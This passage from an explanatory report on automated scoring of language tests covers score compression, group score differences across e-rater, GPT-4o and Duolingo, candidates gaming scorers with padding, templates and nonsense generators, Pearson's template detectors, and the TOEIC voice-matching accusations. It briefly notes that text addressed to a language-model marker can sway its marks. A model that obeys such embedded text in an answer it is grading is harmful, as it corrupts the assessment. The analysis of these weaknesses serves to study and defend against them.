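An invented example shows why this matters even when the average error is small. Suppose human marks for 1,000 essays follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. An engine ranks the essays in the same order as the human markers but shrinks each mark's distance from 60 by 40%, so a 75 becomes 69 and a 45 becomes 51. Its average error is only 3.2 marks, less than at any of the three universities.

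| Mark required | Essays that reach it with human marks | Essays that reach it with the engine's marks |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 159 | 48 |
| 65 | 309 | 202 |
| 50 | 841 | 952 |
| 40 | 977 | 1,000 |

At British universities, a first-class mark usually starts at 70, and the engine removes more than two-thirds of the Firsts. If the pass mark is 50, 111 of the 159 candidates who should fail pass instead. Compression hurts candidates when the cut score is above the average, as it may be for a selective university, and helps them when it is below. On a licensing exam with a low cut score, this may harm the public, and the candidates who pass have no reason to complain.

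The provider could correct the marks in this example by stretching them back out, because the engine ranks the essays correctly. That would work much less well with the models OpRaise tested, which often ranked essays in the wrong order. Stretching would enlarge their mistakes along with the real differences between essays.

### Small errors without any ranking ability

In the physics study, five experts and the five models marked 55 scripts, each containing five short essays. With no guidance, the models' combined marks differed from the experts' average by 13.4 marks out of 100. After the models saw marked sample essays, the gap fell to 3.2. Two experts typically differed by 6.8 marks, so the models seemed to do better than people.

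But the models' ranking of the scripts was almost unrelated to the experts', with a correlation of 0.03. The samples had helped the models give marks at about the right level, but not tell good scripts from bad. Judging by the spread of the human marks, giving every script 66 without reading it would probably have produced marks that differed from the experts' average by only two or three.

The experts' rankings also barely agreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.05. The study therefore has no dependable ranking to compare with the models' rankings and can't show that the models ranked the scripts wrongly. The format is a poor basis for consequential decisions, whether experts or models do the marking.

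### Asking which essay is better

In comparative judgement, a judge sees two pieces of writing and chooses the better one instead of giving each a mark. A computer then combines thousands of these choices into a scale. Human judges have used the method for years. *Comparative Judgement*, from the English exam board AQA, cites a review in which the method's reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.99.

No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments for schools, now uses language models as judges. It first asked models for marks and found that they made large, inexplicable errors even when overall agreement was good. The company's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports that models agree with human judges on about 80% of comparisons, while humans agree with each other on about 85%. Guessing would give 50%. Most disagreements between models and humans are small,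 and the company attributes all the large ones so far to human error.

No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes using the method to assess about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 secondary schools, with teachers making 133,983 comparisons of their own. The company recommends that AI make 90% of the judgements and says this mix still allows two human judgements of each piece.

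These results are encouraging, and a judge who has to choose between two essays can't call both average. But the results come from the company that sells the service, and from school assessments with lower stakes than a visa or a licence. Someone also has to decide where the grade boundaries fall on the scale. A candidate would find a score harder to contest because it depends on comparisons with other people's work. A fair rescore would need new comparisons by human judges, since rereading one essay alone would not reproduce the method.

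Daisy Christodoulou of No More Marking doesn't think agreement with human markers is enough to judge a model by. In Eedi's *AI in Education #1*, she would rather have a model that ignores length and agrees with people 80% of the time than one that agrees 95% of the time because it rewards length. The second model would get worse as soon as candidates discovered that longer answers scored higher.

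### Why a second run of the same engine proves little

A model's consistency with itself is even weaker evidence that its marks are valid than its agreement with examiners. OpRaise had each model mark a sample of 100 essays repeatedly over five days. Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. But at every university, the models matched the examiners' degree class on no more than about 65% of essays.

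Rescoring by the same engine therefore does not help a candidate whose first score was wrong. In the invented example, a candidate who deserved 75 and received 69 would receive 69 again, and the provider could truthfully say that a second marking had confirmed the result.

Re-marking an essay with another company's engine is only a limited check on the first score. The three models in the OpRaise study agreed with one another much more than with the examiners, and all three tended to give marks closer to the middle of the range than the examiners did. At least two of the models gave the same degree class for over 99% of the essays, but all three did so for only 56%, so a split between them could be a useful reason to send an essay to a person.

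A useful rescore needs a marker who is unlikely to repeat the engine's mistakes. For a short medical answer, one expert who hasn't seen the first mark will usually be enough. For an essay, one more opinion is much weaker evidence, so several independent markers would be better. But if markers agree as little as the physics experts did, the average of five marks has a reliability of only about 0.15, and the exam body would help candidates more by changing the task than by marking it again.

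## Score differences between demographic groups

A scoring engine can agree with human markers on most answers and still mark one group of candidates too low. If 5% of candidates share a first language and the engine takes a little off each of their scores, the overall agreement figures will hardly change, because they mostly reflect the other 95%. Detecting the fault requires separate figures for each group.

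### Measuring a difference between groups

A fair marker will often give two groups different average scores, because groups differ in schooling, in how long they have studied English and in who chooses to take the test. A gap alone is therefore not evidence of biased scoring. A better test of the scoring engine is to compare its marks with human marks for the same answers from each group.

*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS studies, includes average scores from 2009 and 2010 for one of the two GRE essays. Human markers gave White test takers 4.00 out of 6 and African American test takers 3.53, a gap of 0.47. ETS's e-rater engine gave them 3.97 and 3.46, a gap of 0.51, which is only 0.04 wider than the gap in the human marks.

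Researchers usually report the result for each group as a standardised mean difference:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{e} - \bar{h}}{\text{SD}}$$

Here *ē* is the group's average engine score, *h̄* is its average human score and SD is a standard deviation of the scores. A negative value means the engine scored the group lower than people did. For African American test takers on this essay, the value was −0.09.

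ETS's guidelines flag an engine for investigation when its average score differs from the human raters' average by more than 0.15 standard deviations for all candidates together, or 0.10 for any one group. For groups, ETS prefers a difference of 0.05 or less. These limits are conventions. A flag doesn't prove bias, and an engine that stays just under the limit for a group can still cause some of its members to fail.

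The choice of standard deviation also affects the SMD. Test takers in mainland China had an SMD of 0.68 on the same essay, partly because their scores were unusually close together. Dividing the same gap by the standard deviation of White test takers' human scores would give 0.60.

Another method compares candidates from different groups who received the same score from human raters or have the same estimated proficiency. Duolingo gives the example of a picture of cricket, which Indian test takers may describe at greater length than other people whose English is just as good. The topic would then raise the Indian test takers' scores.

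Comparing candidates who received the same human score can be misleading, because human scores are partly luck. Suppose group A deserves an average of 4 and group B an average of 3, and luck accounts for a quarter of the variation in each group's human scores. Candidates in group A who received a 4 deserved a 4 on average. Those in group B who received a 4 deserved only 3.75 on average, because a score above their group's average is more likely to reflect good luck. A perfectly fair engine would therefore score them 0.25 lower on average than group A candidates with the same human score, which a careless researcher would mistake for bias.

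### What a tenth of a standard deviation costs

Suppose that half of a group deserves to pass, that scores follow a bell curve, and that the engine marks everyone in the group 0.1 standard deviations too low. Candidates who should have passed by less than that amount now fail, and the pass rate falls from 50% to about 46%. In a group of 10,000, that is about 400 people. The loss is proportionally greater when the cut score is harder to reach:

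| Pass rate with fair scoring | Pass rate with the offset | Share of deserved passes lost |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.1% | 4% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 8% |
| 20% | 17.3% | 13% |
| 10% | 8.4% | 16% |

This offset equals ETS's limit for a group, so an engine could lower pass rates this much without being flagged. The table's figures apply when the engine is the sole marker. If the provider averages the engine's mark with an unbiased human one, the offset halves, and a pass rate of 50% falls only to about 48%.

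### The e-rater studies

ETS researchers have known about group differences in e-rater's scores since the 1990s. In 1999, Burstein and Chodorow compared the engine's scores with those of human raters on essays from the Test of Written English, then part of TOEFL. The engine gave Chinese speakers higher scores than the human raters did, and gave Arabic and Spanish speakers lower ones.

Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) retested this with a newer version of e-rater in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*. On the GRE, human and machine averages were nearly the same for most groups, but not all. On the "issue" essay, which asks for an opinion on a general topic, test takers in mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from people. On the "argument" essay, which asks for a critique of someone else's reasoning, African American test takers averaged about 3.1 from e-rater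 and 3.3 from people. For TOEFL, the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources says in *A Few More e-rater Notes* that Arabic and Hindi speakers do worse with e-rater.

Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, looked for the causes. An early version of their study gives these figures for the issue essay:

| Group | Human average | e-rater average | SMD |
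|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Korea | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
| Asian | 3.50 | 3.59 | +0.09 |

Only the score difference for test takers in mainland China is over the limit here. On the argument essay, e-rater also gave African American test takers and test takers in Taiwan scores low enough to be flagged.

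The contrast with Taiwan is informative because Mandarin is widely spoken in both places. Bridgeman and colleagues concluded that the cause was probably cultural. Coaching schools in mainland China encouraged students to memorise long passages of generic, grammatically correct text. Human markers gave these passages little credit when they were off topic, but e-rater couldn't detect the problem. The gap was also smaller on the argument essay, where a memorised passage is harder to fit in. According to TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, the markers in the 2018 report also found that this "shell text", along with wording copied from the question, was common in essays from China.

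Ramineni and Williamson found that the mainland Chinese essays were longer than average, with more sophisticated vocabulary and more language errors. They also had five expert markers rescore about 400 of the essays whose e-rater and human scores differed most. This review suggested that e-rater gave too much credit for length, penalised language errors too lightly and sometimes gave too little credit for content.

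The differences arise partly because people and e-rater combine evidence differently. A human marker may cap the score at 2 if an essay never addresses the argument. E-rater adds up weighted features, so great length can compensate for that omission. This explains the high scores of Chinese writers well, but it is less clear why e-rater gave African American writers lower marks on the argument essay.

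ETS responded by using e-rater on the GRE only to check the human score. A second person marked the essay if e-rater's score differed from the first person's by more than half a point. In ETS's simulations, this removed the group differences of concern, but 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays would need a second human marker. In a 2014 summary, Bridgeman and colleagues cited the Chinese scores as a reason to prefer this to averaging the human and machine scores.

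According to Shorelight, the GRE now averages the human and e-rater scores when they are close, so half of any group offset in e-rater's score carries into the final score. The engine may have improved since these studies, but only current figures by group could show whether the original reason for caution still applies.

### Language models as markers

Much of the recent work on language models uses PERSUADE, a public collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays by US school students. About 45% of the writers are White, 25% Hispanic and 19% Black, according to *Content vs. Form* (2026). Two trained markers scored each essay from 1 to 6, and a third settled disagreements.

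In 2024, Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score about 13,000 of these essays without training it on marked examples. Its scores averaged about 0.9 points below the human ones overall, and about 1.1 points below for Asian American writers. If a provider added 0.9 to everyone's score to correct the overall gap, Asian American writers' scores would still average about 0.2 points below the human ones.

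The cause is unknown. GPT-4o may be responding to something specific to Asian American writing, but the difference could also arise because language models tend to pull marks towards the middle. Asian American writers had the highest average human marks in the collection, so this would lower their average the most. Comparing GPT-4o's marks for Asian American writers with its marks for other writers at the same level would help to separate the two explanations, with an allowance for chance in the human marks.

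In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained XLNet, an older language model, on human marks from PERSUADE and studied the results. Both researchers work for Cambium, which makes the Texas scoring engine. The human marks already favoured girls over boys and White students over Black students, and XLNet's marks slightly widened these gaps. The model's internal data also contained weak clues to a writer's group. An engine can treat groups differently without being told a student's race, because features of the writing can stand in for it.

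*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested this more directly for first language. The researchers asked GPT-4o to guess from an essay whether the writer was a native English speaker, and separately to score the essay. Its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. The model may be reacting to signs that a writer is non-native, but the essays with the clearest signs may also be the hardest to score.

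The largest of these studies of non-native writers is *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), which used a fine-tuned open-weight model and 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages. Human markers had sorted the essays into three proficiency bands. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to writers with European first languages than to those with East Asian ones, and the languages ranked in nearly the same order. German speakers gained the most. In an earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also overrated German speakers, with an SMD of +0.29. The model placed all four low-band German essays in the test set in the middle band.

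It is uncertain how much of this is bias, because each band covers a range of quality. The top band starts at a human score of 4.0. If German speakers in that band deserved an average of 4.6 and Japanese speakers 4.2, an accurate engine would also score the German speakers higher. Random error in the human marks would also tend to put them ahead if German speakers write better English on average. Neither explanation is needed for the GPT-3.5 result, which compares the model's ratings with human ratings of the same essays, but four essays are too few to show how often such promotions happen.

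Some groups gain and others lose, and the pattern differs between models, so these results don't support a general claim that language models mark non-native writers down. A provider therefore can't rely on a fairness study of another engine, or of the same engine on a different exam.

### How an accent can affect a speaking score

Scoring speech adds a step that can affect groups differently. A speech recogniser first turns the recording into text, and the scoring engine then measures features of both the sound and the text. If a candidate says "I collect the data" and the recogniser writes "I correct the daughter", the mistake can lower the measures of relevance, vocabulary and grammar all at once.

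*Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025), the company's technical manual, describes a more direct effect. One measure of pronunciation is the speech recogniser's confidence in its transcription. Low confidence may mean that the candidate is hard to understand, which the test should count. It may also mean that the recogniser was trained on too few recordings of that accent, and that human listeners would understand the candidate easily.

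Duolingo's speaking scores have a correlation of 0.84 with human marks, compared with 0.85 between two human markers. Naismith and colleagues report these figures for all candidates together, and correlation is a poor way to detect whether a group's scores are consistently too high or too low. If the engine took ten points off every Vietnamese speaker's score, the correlation among Vietnamese speakers wouldn't change.

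Duolingo also checks whether individual questions are harder for some groups than for others with the same proficiency, and revises or retires questions with large, unjustified differences. This helps with problems like the cricket picture, but is much less likely to catch an accent effect that lowers every speaking answer by a similar amount, because no single question would stand out.

Michalowski, Cardwell and colleagues (2025), in *Duolingo English Test*, a separate report on who takes the test, publish average scores for 117 first languages, on a scale from 10 to 160. Some groups do much better in one skill than in another:

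| First language | Speaking | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 90.0 | 106.9 |
| Japanese | 83.3 | 91.8 |
| Mandarin | 98.9 | 106.6 |
| German | 136.6 | 133.1 |
| Arabic | 114.8 | 106.4 |
| Punjabi | 113.7 | 104.0 |
| All tests | 111.2 | 111.0 |

A recogniser that handles Vietnamese accents badly is only one possible cause of the 17-point Vietnamese gap. Vietnamese speakers may have had more practice in writing than in speaking. Their writing average is also well above their reading and listening averages, both below 98, so unusually high writing scores account for about half of the gap. Michalowski and colleagues warn that group differences mix bias with real differences in ability, and that the people who take the test aren't representative of their language groups. Having people mark a random set of recordings from each group would show how much of the gap comes from the engine.

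The differences by gender are small. Women average 112.0 in speaking and 112.1 in writing, compared with 110.6 and 110.0 for men. These averages can't show bias in either direction. ETS has long published TOEFL averages by native language and gender, which have the same limitation.

In ordinary PTE scoring, only the engine marks pronunciation, which avoids human prejudice about accents. It also means there are no human pronunciation marks to compare with the engine's, so Pearson would have to commission separate human marking to check whether the engine scores some accents systematically higher or lower than human markers do.

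Disability raises similar problems. Duolingo offers 50% more time per question, assistive devices and other arrangements on request. But it measures fluency partly by words per second, and extra time doesn't help a candidate whose stammer lowers that rate. Duolingo's report on test takers breaks scores down by age, gender, language and region, but not by disability.

The evidence on writing is more reassuring. *Comparing Human and Automated Essay Scoring for Prospective Graduate Students* (Buzick, Oliveri and colleagues, 2016) examined essays by people with and without learning disabilities or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Average human and machine scores were similar for all the groups, although the groups' essays differed in features such as length and spelling. Averages could still hide scoring problems for people with a less common disability.

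### When the human marks are biased

Almost all of these comparisons treat the human mark as correct. If human markers undervalue a dialect and the engine learns to do the same, the SMD will be zero and the engine will pass the test. An engine that is fairer than the human markers can fail it. If human markers score a group 0.3 standard deviations too low and the engine scores it only 0.1 too low, the SMD is +0.2 and the engine is flagged as too generous to that group, even though it still scores the group too low.

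Even when candidates' names are hidden, human markers can react to a dialect or to errors typical of speakers of a particular first language. Ramineni and Williamson therefore asked whether the score differences reflected faults in e-rater, in human scoring or in both.

Defenders of automated scoring can reply that an engine reduces some human biases. It doesn't get tired or compare an essay with the one before. It also learns from many markers, so if some are harsh towards a group and others are lenient, their prejudices partly cancel out. This is a good argument about biases that vary between markers, but it fails for a bias that most markers share, which the engine will learn as though it were part of the rubric.

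Researchers can partly avoid the problem by using evidence other than essay marks. ETS compared human and e-rater scores with candidates' undergraduate grades and their results on other parts of the GRE. The e-rater scores were generally more closely related to these measures, which suggests that human marks aren't always the better standard. ETS's guidelines also call for checking these relationships separately for each group.

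Lee, Breland and Muraki (2002) used a related method to check 81 essay topics in *Comparability of TOEFL CBT Essay Prompts for Different Native Language Groups*. They matched speakers of East Asian and European languages on their other English scores, so they didn't have to assume the essay marks were right. The Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC) matched GMAT candidates on background, including intended degree, gender and age, before comparing their essay scores.

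These methods have weaknesses too, since two people with equal listening scores may not write equally well, and university grades can be biased. But if essay marks, other test scores and later grades all suggest that an engine scores a group too low, together they are much stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

### Why one appeal cannot reveal an offset

An offset of 0.1 standard deviations is too small to see in one person's result. On Duolingo's speaking scale, it is about 2.3 points, which is less than both the five-point step between scores and the standard error of measurement of 5.7 points.

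Having a human mark the answer again doesn't help much in detecting bias against a group. Suppose human and engine marks are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.8. If the engine is fair to a group, a human marker will give a higher mark than the engine about half the time. If the engine marks the group 0.1 standard deviations too low, that share rises only to about 56%. A candidate whose score goes up can't tell whether the cause was bias or ordinary disagreement between markers, and bias may have lowered the engine's mark even if the human's mark is lower still.

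The provider can find the offset because it can look at many candidates together. Under the same assumptions, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference of this size with about 300 answers from the group, chosen at random and marked by both the engine and a person. Appeals can't replace that sample, because the people who appeal are not typical of their group. An individual complaint can still help if it leads someone to collect the data. GMAC did its study after a British candidate raised a concern about how the software scored essays.

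Unfair scoring is hardest to detect in small groups. With only 30 double-marked answers, a fair engine would appear to exceed ETS's 0.10 limit nearly 40% of the time by chance, and a real offset could easily go unnoticed. For a language with few test takers, the provider may have to combine several years of results or pay for extra human marking.

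## Gaming the scorer and disputes over accusations

Test takers in mainland China who used memorised passages to raise their e-rater scores were gaming the engine, meaning they exploited the way it scores without having the ability being tested. Exam providers now use software to detect gaming and impersonation. This software also makes mistakes, which can harm a candidate more than an ordinary marking error.

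### Why length and stock phrases can raise a score

In a timed exam, good writers usually produce more text, use rarer words and connect their points with phrases such as "on the contrary". An engine that learns to reward these features will predict human marks fairly well as long as candidates write naturally.

Suppose essays in the training set score half a mark higher, on average, for every extra 100 words, because stronger writers write more. The engine learns to add half a mark per 100 words. A candidate who pads an essay with 200 empty words gains a full mark from the engine, and perhaps nothing from a human reader. A validation study would barely show this problem if few of its essays were padded. But once coaching schools teach candidates to pad their essays, the engine becomes less accurate than it was in the study.

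A memorised passage can supply length, rare words, linking phrases and correct grammar. Language models give more weight to meaning, but those that marked university essays in the OpRaise study still tended to give higher marks for length and rich vocabulary. Text addressed to the model can also influence its marks.

### Nonsense essays and e-rater

In a 2001 ETS study, Donald Powers and colleagues explained to writing experts how e-rater worked and invited them to trick it. The experts wrote GRE essays that they hoped would score higher or lower than they deserved, and two trained people marked the same essays for comparison. The experts were better at getting scores that were too high than too low. One of the most successful entries repeated the same few paragraphs 37 times.

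Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT, became the best-known critic of automated essay scoring. The New York Times reported in 2012 that e-rater had given 6 out of 6 to a 716-word essay he had padded with more than a dozen nonsensical sentences, and 5 to a well-argued essay of 567 words. In 2014, Perelman and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense. One of its essays scored 5.4 out of 6 on MY Access!, another company's engine, and e-rater also gave BABEL essays high scores.

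ETS replied that a person also marks the essays on high-stakes tests such as the GRE. This is a good defence of the GRE, where ETS discards the engine's score if it differs greatly from the human marker's, but a weaker one for any test on which most essays get only a machine score.

ETS researchers later built a filter to catch essays from the BABEL generator. Perelman replied in 2020 that the filter was unnecessary because no candidate could run the generator in an exam room. He thought the real problem was that coaching companies taught students to exploit the same flaws from memory.

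### Memorised templates on PTE Academic

Pearson has published the most detail about this kind of coaching. A template is a prepared text with gaps for the topic. The candidate memorises an introduction, some all-purpose arguments and a conclusion, and fills the gaps with words from the question. In the Pearson paper *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, Hughes and Clesham (2024) report that some candidates even decide which colours and numbers they will mention when describing a picture before they have seen it, though this trick doesn't score very well.

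Hughes and Clesham prefer the word "gaming" to "cheating" because candidates' intentions vary. Some candidates speak like robots or imitate a British accent because a coach told them the engine would score it higher. Good essays share many phrases, so a detector has to distinguish an answer that contains a few useful expressions from one that is largely memorised.

PTE's scoring engine has given zero to off-topic answers since the test began in 2009, but newer templates can look relevant to almost any topic. In 2022, Pearson added detectors for the essay and two speaking tasks. They give each answer a gaming score from 0 to 1, based partly on how closely it resembles known templates and how much original content it contains. In this first phase, any answer whose gaming score was above a threshold automatically got zero.

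### How accurate the detector is

*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes Pearson's essay detector, which compares short runs of words in the essay with known templates and with the question, allowing for small spelling differences. It then measures how much of the essay matches neither. A statistical model trained on human labels uses these measurements to determine whether to flag the essay.

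Experts labelled 319 PTE essays as having little or no templating, some, or a lot. The detector was supposed to flag only the last group. Samant and colleagues trained it on 213 of the essays and tested it on the other 106:

| Essays | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training set, heavily templated | 78 | 32 |
| Training set, other | 4 | 99 |
| Test set, heavily templated | 32 | 23 |
| Test set, other | 0 | 51 |

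On the test set, every flag was correct, but the detector caught only 58% of the heavily templated essays. Pearson chose a high threshold to avoid penalising honest candidates. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but only 51 essays could have been wrongly flagged, which is too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of such essays would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 51.

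Hughes and Clesham report a larger check, in which two people and the detector separately judged 2,000 randomly chosen essays. The two people agreed on 1,530, and the detector flagged 16 essays that both had cleared. Hughes and Clesham call this a false-positive rate of 1.04%, but they divide the 16 by all 1,530, including essays that both people judged to be gamed. The rate for honest candidates should be based only on the essays that both people cleared. If those made up half of the 1,530, the rate would be 2.1%.

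Pearson then reviewed the 16 essays again, found a lot of known template text in each and decided that the detector had been right every time. Pearson may be right, since the detector has a far longer list of templates than any person can remember. But the reviewers presumably knew that the software had flagged these essays, which could have influenced their judgment. The calculation also leaves out the 470 essays on which the two people disagreed, where an accusation is hardest to justify. In a similar check of 1,000 spoken answers, the two people agreed on 823, and the detector flagged none that both had cleared.

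After each update to the essay detector, Samant and colleagues saw detection rates jump and then decline as influencers and forums recommended new templates. They also found that online advisers increasingly tell candidates that a template alone won't earn a high score and that they have to address the question in correct English.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Suppose 2% of 100,000 essays are templated, and a detector flags 90% of those and 1% of honest essays. It would flag 1,800 of the 2,000 templated essays and 980 of the 98,000 honest ones, so 35% of the 2,780 flagged candidates would be innocent.

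The same detector gives very different results when gaming is rarer or more common:

| Essays that are templated | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged candidates who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 450 | 995 | 69% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 980 | 35% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 9% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 1% |

A provider could truthfully say in every case that the detector clears 99% of honest candidates. The figure in the last column is more useful to a flagged candidate, but it depends on how common gaming is, which the provider usually has to estimate. If coaching declines because the detector works, a larger share of the remaining flags will be false.

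### A zero that needs its own appeal

A zero from the detector differs from a low mark for writing, and a candidate needs different evidence to challenge it. Someone accused of using a template would want to see which template the software matched and which sentences it counted. Pearson could show this, because each template on its list can be traced to a website or forum. But Hughes and Clesham don't mention telling candidates that a zero came from the detector, and PTE doesn't promise in its published rules to give reasons after a rescore. A candidate could pay for a rescore without knowing that the dispute was about originality.

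The outcome of an appeal would also depend partly on who reviewed the essay. In a separate exercise, Samant and colleagues had two people judge 4,000 essays as templated or not. The second person cleared 16% of the essays that the first had flagged, and flagged 39% of those that the first had cleared. Reviewers also tend to give an unfamiliar template the benefit of the doubt, and recognise it only after seeing nearly the same words in several essays.

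Hughes and Clesham describe Pearson's plan for a second phase, in which human markers would score the content of two speaking tasks after seeing one of three labels, ranging from "Little to no evidence of gaming" to "Significant evidence of gaming". People have also marked the content of essays since August 2025, so a mistaken flag is less likely to stand without anyone reading the answer.

The labels could help markers who don't know a template, but they could also anchor markers' judgement. Pearson tested the plan on 998 people and found a correlation of 0.95 between speaking scores under the old and new systems. The markers in that trial didn't see the labels, so it couldn't show how the labels affect their judgement. Pearson also planned to train the detector on the markers' decisions. If the labels sway the markers, the detector will partly be learning from its own earlier output.

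Pearson now says that markers see only the answer. That may mean the company has dropped the labels, or only that it hides names and photographs.

### The TOEIC affair

The fullest record of a disputed accusation comes from the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), an ETS test that the UK accepted for visas from 2011. In February 2014, the BBC programme *Panorama* showed staff at a test centre letting other people take the speaking test for candidates. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, suspended the test and asked ETS to check all results since 2011.

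ETS used voice recognition software to look for the same voice in tests taken under different names. It used the findings to decide whether a score was genuine, not to score anyone's English. According to *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, the software found possible matches in 88% of 66,471 tests. Two trained listeners then checked each match and rejected 42% of them because of some doubt.

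ETS sorted the UK tests into three groups:

| ETS's finding | UK tests | What the Home Office did |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid: clear evidence of a stand-in | 33,663 (58%) | Cancelled the visa if it could identify the person |
| Questionable: for example, a test centre with many invalid results | 22,476 (39%) | Required a new test and an interview to extend the visa |
| Cleared | 2,222 (4%) | Accepted the result |

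By March 2019, at least 11,356 people with invalid or questionable results had left the UK, including 2,468 whom the Home Office had removed by force. Some may have left for other reasons.

Fraud was certainly widespread. Courts had convicted 25 people who helped to organise it, and the National Audit Office reached the same conclusion from the unusual scores and the prosecutions. It is much harder to say how many innocent people the response affected. ETS had never used voice recognition on TOEIC before, and it ran no pilot or control group for that test. Five officials, none of them an expert in the technology, went to the US to see the process in 2014. The Home Office cancelled visas for two years before asking a specialist how reliable the matches were.

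That specialist estimated that well under 1% of people were wrongly identified. He started from a 2% error rate in a pilot on TOEFL and assumed that the human listeners had reduced it. An expert for the National Union of Students had earlier suggested that the software could be wrong in up to 20% of cases and human listeners in up to 30%. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used, and neither could listen to many recordings.

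The auditors also found odd results that the Home Office hadn't investigated. About 100 "invalid" speaking tests had scores too low for a student visa, although anyone paying for a stand-in would expect a fluent English speaker. The Home Office replied that some visas required only a low score.

The cross-party Public Accounts Committee later concluded that the Home Office had "rushed" to accuse students without checking whether the evidence was reliable, as reported in PoliticsHome's *Home Office slammed over 'staggering' rush to accuse international students of cheating*.

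### What the accused could see

ETS didn't release the voice recordings at first. It refused to give one student any exam data, saying that it destroyed such data after two years. Others received only short clips, without the metadata that would show when and where they were recorded. ETS later adopted a policy of supplying the clips on request.

Some students who obtained their recordings heard a stranger's voice. Either a stand-in had taken the test or someone had attached the wrong recording to the student's name, so the most important piece of evidence couldn't settle the dispute. To rule out a mix-up, the accused needed records held by ETS or by test centres, some of which were run by criminals.

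One student told the auditors that the Home Office had accused him of cheating in Leicester on a day when he took the test in London. He had bank transactions to show where he had been. The reply was that he could still have used a stand-in.

Students also struggled to get a hearing. In most cases, they couldn't appeal directly against the finding and had to argue that the decision breached their human rights. Some could appeal only after leaving the UK, until the courts ruled in December 2017 that this gave them too little protection. Migrant Voice, a charity, told the auditors that many students had spent more than £40,000 on legal challenges.

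By March 2019, people with TOEIC results on their files had won 3,714 appeals at the First-tier Tribunal, where immigration appeals start, and the Home Office had won 5,563. Many of these people may have won for reasons other than innocence, such as having a British child, so the 40% success rate doesn't show how many were innocent. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost, up to September 2016. In 17% of them, the tribunal accepted that the person had taken the test honestly, and in another 57% the Home Office failed to prove cheating.

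### How the tribunals ruled

In 2016, the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal, ruled for two accused students in *SM and Qadir*. It held that the Home Office had produced just enough evidence to require an answer from the students. But it found "multiple frailties" in the general evidence and, after hearing the students, decided that the Home Office hadn't proved they were dishonest. Counsel's *SM and another v Secretary of State the Home Department* reports that the judges accepted without hesitation the students' voice recognition expert, who strongly criticised the Home Office's evidence.

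The Home Office brought fuller evidence to later cases. In *DK and RK* (2022), the Upper Tribunal judges called this evidence "amply sufficient" to prove cheating unless the accused had a credible answer. They accepted that the voice matching might have a false-positive rate of 1%, or possibly 3%. If 1% to 3% of the UK results classed as invalid were wrong, that would be about 340 to 1,010 tests.

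The judges gave great weight to how common the fraud was. ETS had cancelled every result from the college where one of the two had taken her test, and the judges described both test centres in the case as "fraud factories". Their reasoning is sound, because an accusation is more likely to be true where fraud is common, just as fewer flags are false when half of all essays are templated. But this general evidence counts against everyone who took a test at a corrupt centre, including any honest person who happened to choose it.

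The false-positive rate also measures only how often the software and listeners wrongly decide that two recordings have the same voice. It leaves out how often a recording is filed under the wrong person's name, which was the explanation both of the accused relied on.

The judges thought it unlikely that results had been credited to the wrong candidates. They reasoned that the system gave each candidate a unique number at login, and that a centre selling fraudulent passes would take care to credit them to its customers. An expert for one of the accused could point to gaps in the records but not to any actual mix-up. The judges' reasons are good, but nobody had measured the error rate.

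With no documents to prove their innocence, the accused had to rely on memory. The tribunal disbelieved one of them partly because he recalled 10 to 12 people at a test he had taken eight years earlier, while the records showed 27. A wrong guess after so long is weak evidence of lying. The case against the other was stronger because she couldn't explain how the Home Office had received a second, better result in her name from a test she said she had never taken.

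Speaking good English didn't help accused candidates much either, because the tribunal held that someone who could pass might still cheat, for instance out of fear of failing. The Upper Tribunal's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Varkey & Anor* (2024) concerns a nurse who had reached the required level in speaking on another English test shortly before the disputed one. His lawyers argued that some centres ran two copies of the test, one for the candidates and one for stand-ins in a hidden room, and sent ETS only the stand-ins' copy, so an honest candidate would notice nothing.

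The judges ruled against him. They accepted that this method was possible but found no credible evidence that his college had used it. They also found his account unreliable. He said he had taken an earlier speaking test on a Monday, but ETS didn't run that type of test on Mondays. ETS had matched nine of the ten recordings from his disputed test session to other candidates.

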